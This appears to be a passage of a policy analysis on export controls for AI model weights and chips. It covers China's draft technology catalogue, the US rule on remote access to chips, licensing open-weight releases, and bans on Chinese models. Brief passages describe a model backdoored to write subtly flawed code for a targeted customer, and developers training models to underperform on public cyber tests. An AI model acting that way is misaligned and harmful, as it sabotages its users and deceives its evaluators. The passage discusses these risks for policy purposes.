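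The first test uses the same number as the diffusion rule and would probably cover few Chinese models at present. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, so a model of the same design would need roughly ten times as much training data to reach the threshold. The size test is much stricter in practice. It counts every weight, including those that a mixture-of-experts model doesn't use for a given token.

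| Model | Weights | Test it meets | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Open |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | Size | Open since November |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Open version, according to Rong |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | Closed |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking, according to Rong | Open |
| Qwen3-Max | About 1 trillion | Neither numerical test | API only |

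Tunguz gave the size of Qwen 3.8 as 2.4 trillion weights, and TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives it as 3.5 trillion. Either size would be over the limit. A developer could stay under the limit by training a model with 1.9 trillion weights, and better methods might make it as capable as a larger one.

The ranking test would be harder to avoid, but also harder to apply. Rong counts V4-Pro among the world's top ten without naming a ranking, although in the spring CAISI had put the model about eight months behind the American leaders. Officials would have to choose the benchmarks and decide whether two versions of one model take two places. A Chinese model could also drop out of the top ten, and so no longer meet the test, because American companies had released better ones.

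### Separate entries for cyberattack technology

The ministries would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws, according to the Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026). Mutating code means rewriting it, usually so that security software no longer recognises it. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said such technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure and would be dangerous if non-state groups obtained it. BIS had given much the same reason for controlling American weights.

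The milder treatment of flaw-finding makes sense, since a bank needs to find flaws in its own systems but has little use for malware. It is less clear how either entry applies to a general model that can do both. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. If the prohibition covers any model with that ability, Z.ai could not lawfully publish a successor, but if it covers only software made for building exploits, Z.ai could keep publishing its models.

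Under either reading, the controls cannot reach GLM-5.3 itself. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that week that anyone could already download it.

### What the ministries would leave alone

The commerce ministry counts a transfer as an export if restricted technology moves from China to another country. Xie and Huang report that a company can therefore offer a restricted model to foreigners through an API, a website or an app without a license, and can put a lightweight version on a customer's own device. Installing the full model on servers abroad is an export, because it means sending the weights. If the servers belong to the company's own cloud, the ministry would use automatic licensing.

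The draft controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A developer about to release a new open-weight model can't rely on this exclusion, because the model isn't public yet. For such releases, the Ministry of Commerce promised automatic licenses, which would let developers export almost as soon as they file, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

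| | US diffusion rule | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already public | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| First publication of new weights | No license | Automatic license if restricted |
| Access through an API | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Company's own servers abroad | License exception, with security conditions | Automatic license |
| Effect of other models | Exempt below a level set by the best open-weight model | Restricted if in the world's top ten |

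The draft differs most from American rules in its treatment of first publication. A Chinese developer with a model over one of the thresholds would need a license before posting the weights, even if officials granted it the same day, while an American developer needs no permission. Chinese officials would learn of each such release in advance, and they could later make the license harder to get without a new law.

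The draft has no equivalent of the foreign availability procedure, but the commerce ministry said it would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, which might have a similar effect. Until the ministry does so, a license requirement for ERNIE 5.0 has the same weakness as the American control on weights. If the ministry refused to let the Brazilian bank have a copy, the bank could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

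### Registration in the meantime

From October 16 until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register each export in advance on a government website, including exports already under way. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The company must report details including the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The announcement does not mention any approval.

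An open-weight release probably counts as licensing for use abroad, since terms like DeepSeek's MIT license let anyone in the world use the model. Developers seem to have read the draft controls that way. On October 22, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account said AI companies could go on selling their products as usual.

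Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro is better evidence than the account's assurances. The company posted the weights in early November, less than three weeks after the duty began, although the model is well over the size limit. Any filing it had to make did not delay the release for long.

### Effects on foreign supply

The draft would not affect models that people have already downloaded, and it would have little effect on new ones if officials issue the automatic licenses as promised. It would instead reduce the supply of closed-weight models that Chinese companies install privately for foreign customers, which can still count as foreign availability under Part 768.

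The draft could increase the supply of open weights. Suppose Baidu wants foreign banks to run its ERNIE model on their own servers. If it keeps the weights private, it needs a license for each bank and might be refused. Publishing the weights would require only one automatic license, and any bank could then download them. Baidu would lose the fees for the weights, so it might still prefer to sell API access, but an undecided company would have a new reason to publish.

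Rong's account of the draft's origins also suggests that open releases were not the main target. In 2025 the AI agent company Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The registration duty emphasizes ownership, licensing and foreign control, which fits that kind of transaction much better than the release of open weights on Hugging Face.

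Analysts mostly expect exports to continue. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who said the list would keep core technologies from flowing out without impeding international exchange. Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics said it would take time to assess such a broad announcement, but that in most cases export control does not mean an export ban, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). ChinaTechNews reported concern that the rules could make it harder for Chinese companies to take their models overseas.

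The risk to open releases probably lies in how officials use the license later. An automatic license puts almost no burden on developers as long as Beijing sees open models as a way to win users and influence. If a Chinese open-weight model were used in a serious attack on Chinese hospitals or banks, the ministries could stop granting licenses automatically. DeepSeek's own release policy, adopted in December, already allows it to withhold its most dangerous models.

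### Negotiating a limit on publication

US law requires the President to try to negotiate an end to foreign supply only after the President overrides a finding of foreign availability, and nobody has made such a finding for model weights. But the Chinese draft would make such talks more practical, because a ministry that licenses open releases can agree to withhold some licenses.

China Money Network reports that China and the United States agreed to begin discussions on AI after President Xi's visit to the United States. When presenting the draft, the Chinese commerce ministry's spokesperson also called for cooperation with other countries against the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it.

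The two governments could discuss a joint limit on publishing the weights of models that are best at cyberattacks. They would first need to agree on a measure. Thresholds of 10^26 operations or 2 trillion weights would not work because they don't measure skill at attacks. A better rule would set a threshold score on a test of building exploits. If the threshold were full control of five of the 41 targets in ExploitBench, for example, Moonshot could still have published Kimi K3, which took full control of none. Testers would have to remove a model's safeguards and train it further on attacks before scoring it.

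The limit could be a delay instead of a permanent ban. If defenders need nine months to patch and an equally good open-weight model would normally appear after five, making developers wait nine months would spare defenders four months of exposure. The delay would hurt defenders who depend on open-weight models, such as the Brazilian bank, unless they could use a hosted model in the meantime.

Violations would be easy to detect because publishing is public, but by then the model could not be recalled. Each government would therefore have to rely on tests that the other carried out before release. The most realistic tests use unpatched flaws, which neither government would want to show the other. The tests could use older, public flaws instead, but developers could train a model to do badly on those and well on others.

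The agreement would also have to cover developers in third countries, because a single release from one of them would defeat it. The United States would need a legal way to comply, since the EAR does not control published weights.

China has an interest in a limit on releasing model weights, because its hospitals and power stations also run flawed software and its ministries want to keep AI-written malware from non-state groups. But Chinese companies would lose much more than the leading American ones, because they compete largely by giving their weights away. The American companies already keep their best weights private and could go on selling access to them. Beijing would probably want something in return, perhaps more access to chips or relief from sanctions. On October 21, the commerce ministry objected to American measures against Chinese developers, according to Xinhua's *China firmly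 opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

For the United States, a joint limit would keep dangerous skills from criminals and from states that cannot train such models. It would also keep controls on American weights useful against them for longer. It would do much less about China, because a Chinese developer that could not publish its model would still have the weights, and the Chinese government could presumably get them. American officials mainly worried about Chinese intelligence would gain little from the agreement and might object to giving up chip controls for it. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted by China Money Network, thought the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and warned that Washington might soon retaliate with its own restrictions.

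Advance notice would be easier to agree on than a ban. Each government could notify the other a few weeks before a developer published a model that scored above an agreed threshold on a cyber test, so that software companies could release patches quickly. China's interim registration already requires exporters to describe the technology and its intended use before they export it. The ministries would have to require cyber test results as well.

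## Controls on chips, publication and use in place of weights

The United States cannot count on an agreement with China about publication, so it also has to consider what it can do alone. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints". That mostly means acting before publication, by controlling either the chips a developer needs for training or the decision to publish. After publication, a government can still forbid its own agencies and contractors to use a model, but this does not remove the copies that attackers already have.

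### The rule on remote access to chips

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could legally rent them. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips that required a license for export to China.

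In the rule that rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security also closed much of this gap by controlling the chips rather than the rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data centre supplying a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. This control has a stronger legal basis than the June letter to Anthropic, because shipping a chip from California to Malaysia is plainly an export.

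The requirement applies to data centres worldwide. It also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

Data centre operators can need a license even for chips they already have. An operator that begins supplying such customers above the limit needs a license for the change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the operator took no part in the original export. Operators that were already supplying them have 90 days to get a license or stop. Those that do neither "face future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying more chips.

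Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for US-headquartered companies are exempt, subject to monthly reporting, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) describes the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

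The Brazilian bank can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its supplier now needs an American license to send it the advanced chips needed to run the model. The bank could instead rent chips in an American company's data center, but it would lose some of the privacy that made an open-weight model attractive.

### How much computing the limit allows

BIS set the limit for data centres at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H200s.

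The H800 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 had the same TPP. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, so 760 chips would need about 3,670 hours, or five months. Scaling that by the number of training operations gives a rough idea of what a developer could train just below the limit:

| Model | Training operations | Time with 760 chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 9 months |
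| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| A model at the diffusion rule's threshold | 10^26 | Almost 13 years |

These times assume that developers train as efficiently as DeepSeek did with V3, and they exclude experiments and failed runs. Even so, the limit seems well placed. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips to train a model like V3 slowly, but it would need a license to rent enough to train anything near the scale that worried BIS in 2025.

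A company might try to rent just under the limit from several data centres. BIS adds together centres linked to work as one, and unlinked centres are poorly suited to training because the chips must constantly exchange results. Running a finished model is much easier to split between unlinked centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese laboratories may move training home and run their models overseas.

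The rule could still slow them down. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that chips rented overseas could account for about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. If a developer lost a third of its chips and could not replace them, a four-month training run would take six months. That could lengthen the cyber lag from five months to seven. A hospital that takes nine months to patch would then be exposed for two months instead of four.

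The actual delay could easily be shorter. A developer can prioritize training over other work or find methods that need less computation, as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash. The delay will also be hard to measure, because American companies are restricting distillation at the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both restrictions, so a year of slow progress in Chinese models would not prove that the chip rule worked.

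The rule does almost nothing to restrict the use of weights already online. Three ordinary servers with eight H200s each have about 3.4 terabytes of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3. Those 24 chips are about 3 percent of the limit, so a Chinese hacking group could rent them from a data centre with few other Chinese customers without anyone needing a license under the new provision.

### Whether China can get comparable chips elsewhere

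Foreign availability matters for chips too. If Chinese companies could buy enough comparable chips at home, American suppliers would lose sales and the rule would achieve little else. Exporters probably cannot use Part 768 to raise the issue, because BIS placed the five-country requirement under regional stability and wrote the data centre requirement as a control on end use. The four criteria are still a reasonable guide to whether chips are available abroad.

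Chinese chips meet two of the criteria fairly easily, since Huawei and Alibaba are non-US companies that supply them in China. Their quality is improving, and DeepSeek already relies on Huawei chips for some of its work. In September, Alibaba's chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, though that is little evidence of how it compares with Nvidia's best.

The best evidence that Chinese chips fall short in quality or quantity is that Chinese companies rented American ones abroad. ABC News reports that when the rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of the company's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres overseas. Executives may want an excuse for delays, but they also have good reasons not to alarm shareholders.

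The quantity criterion works much better for chips than for weights, because a chip that Alibaba is using to train Qwen is not available to Moonshot. Even if Huawei made a chip as good as Nvidia's, the American control would still have some effect until Huawei could make enough of them. A buyer with enough electricity can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

A more immediate problem is the number of American chips already in China. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be about a million chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000. Because these chips are American, they do not legally count as foreign availability, but they are still available to the adversary, as the computers in Goodman's study were.

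American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would deny applications to export H200-class chips to China and began reviewing them case by case. Among other conditions, a product's shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. Nvidia had nevertheless stopped shipping the H200 to China by November.

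Part 768's remedy for foreign supply is to negotiate an end to it, which also suits chips better than weights. Chip factories need specialised machines, and ABC News reports that one Senate proposal would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. But the remote access rule also gives Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, much as American encryption limits once led customers to buy from Baltimore Technologies and Brokat.

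The rule could delay the next model and limit how many AI agents a hostile state's hackers can run at once. It is unlikely to stop an attack on an important target, because the state can reserve domestic or smuggled chips for its intelligence services. Criminals need few chips and are unlikely to tell a data centre who they are. The rule would affect them only if it delayed the next open-weight release.

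### Licensing the release of American weights

A government could instead require permission before a developer publishes a model. Under American export law, by contrast, weights stop being subject to the EAR as soon as they count as published. Anthropic has proposed mandatory safety testing for sufficiently powerful models, including open ones, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale copying of models. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the company's cyber concerns as credible. But it warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies, of which Anthropic is one, and will not stop sophisticated actors.

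An August article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce the risks to acceptable levels. Much of the industry opposes stronger measures. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a joint letter against a ban on open weights, and OpenAI joined them days later, according to CEPA, a think tank.

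*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the US administration's new framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### Whether weights are speech

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before they speak. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

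One argument against treating weights as speech is that hardly anyone reads them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says that weights function primarily as instructions for machines, unlike source code, which people use to express ideas to each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* uses similar reasoning to defend a bill that would restrict transmitting weights when a developer cannot certify that the model is safe enough. It argues that such a law regulates weights because of what they do, and that they generally express nothing.

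This argument is persuasive when applied to someone who downloads a model to write code, but less so when applied to a researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can study how the model works. A developer could also argue that a model's answers are words that people want to read, so restricting the weights restricts access to those words. No court has settled which of these views is right.

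Vagle's advice is therefore sensible, because building in protections is a small burden compared with losing the whole system in court. When courts let the government require advance permission for speech, they generally expect it to set clear standards, decide quickly, allow prompt access to a judge and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. BIS's usual methods would do badly by these measures. Commerce acted against Anthropic without published criteria, and Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from ordinary judicial review. The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case objected to much the same combination. If Congress wants to license publication, it would do better to write a new law than to let BIS narrow the exclusion for published items.

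Foreign availability could matter in court even if weights receive only the limited protection that Junger won for source code. When a law restricts speech because of its function, judges usually require the government to show that the restriction would materially reduce the harm. A developer refused permission could point to an equally capable Chinese model on Hugging Face. BIS can decline to consider such a model under Part 768, but government lawyers would still have to explain to a judge what refusing permission had achieved.

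### If foreign developers keep publishing

A practical objection to an American license is that it would bind only developers within reach of American law. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. An article in Just Security adds that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about foreign risks or misuse at home.

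Recent releases support the objection. When Amazon published Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been online for almost four weeks. Refusing Amazon a license would have denied attackers very little, at least in general ability.

The objection fails if an American developer is about to publish first. For example, if its model can exploit flaws that no open-weight model can, and a foreign equivalent would appear five months later, delaying publication by five months gives defenders five more months. Publication is certain to put the weights within attackers' reach, whereas a closed-weight model might never be stolen. Publication might also bring the foreign equivalent forward, because other developers could build on the American weights directly.

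This argument justifies only a narrow license requirement. Officials would compare each new model with the best open-weight model from any country on individual tests, in areas such as building exploits. They would require a license only if the new model were clearly ahead, and the requirement would end once someone else published an equally capable model. DeepSeek's policy for its own releases uses a similar comparison.

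A developer could get around such a system in small steps by publishing a model slightly better than the best open one, since each release would become the standard for the next. Officials could prevent this by comparing new models with the best one available six months earlier, but they would then sometimes restrict a model when an equally good one was already online.

The requirement would rarely apply today, because the leading American companies keep their best weights private. It would mainly guard against one of them deciding to release its best weights. The delay would hinder criminals most, because they usually cannot train an advanced model or steal one from a well-protected company. A capable intelligence service might have other ways to get the same abilities, but weaker states without one would also have to wait.

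### Barring Chinese models from use

In November 2026, the chairs of two House committees proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban is meant to protect American users from the models. It does not keep the models from adversaries, since the Chinese government and criminals in the United States can use GLM-5.3 whether or not an American power company does.

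One risk is sabotage. A developer could train a model to write subtly flawed code when it recognises a particular customer's software, and testers might never try the input that triggers it. Another risk is weak safeguards, like those CAISI found in DeepSeek's models, which might make it easier for a criminal to manipulate a company's system. A third risk, data leaking to China, applies mainly to Chinese hosted services, not to weights that a company runs on its own servers.

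Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, is more worried about dependence. She argues that China is repeating Huawei's approach to telecoms by giving the weights away, selling the technology around them and profiting from the resulting dependence. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a phone company relies on its supplier for parts and repairs, while downloaded weights keep working if the developer disappears. The dependence would come from Chinese hosting, chips or later versions of the model.

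Some of the pressure for restrictions has more to do with trade. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented Chinese models partly as a problem of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, when he warned that "open source is not open season on American IP." Dumping may be a reason for some trade measure, but it doesn't affect whether a model is safe to run in a hospital.

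The administration has also considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports from the United States to listed companies. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described their listing as almost certain. Listing could make a company's future models harder to train, but it would not by itself stop Americans from downloading models the company has already released.

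A ban on using Chinese models could close one route for states into government systems and power stations. It would do less against criminals, though it would remove some systems that are easy to manipulate, and it could make defence worse. A hospital under a strict ban could not investigate a breach with GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face did, even if its attackers were using the same model. Lawmakers could avoid most of this harm by allowing security teams to run Chinese models on isolated machines.

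They would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. American companies fine-tune Chinese weights and, as Nvidia has done, train their own models on the outputs of Chinese ones. A fine-tuned copy could well keep a hidden flaw from the original, so a ban aimed at sabotage should cover it. A model merely trained on some of the original's outputs is less likely to have the flaw, and banning all such models would exclude many American ones.
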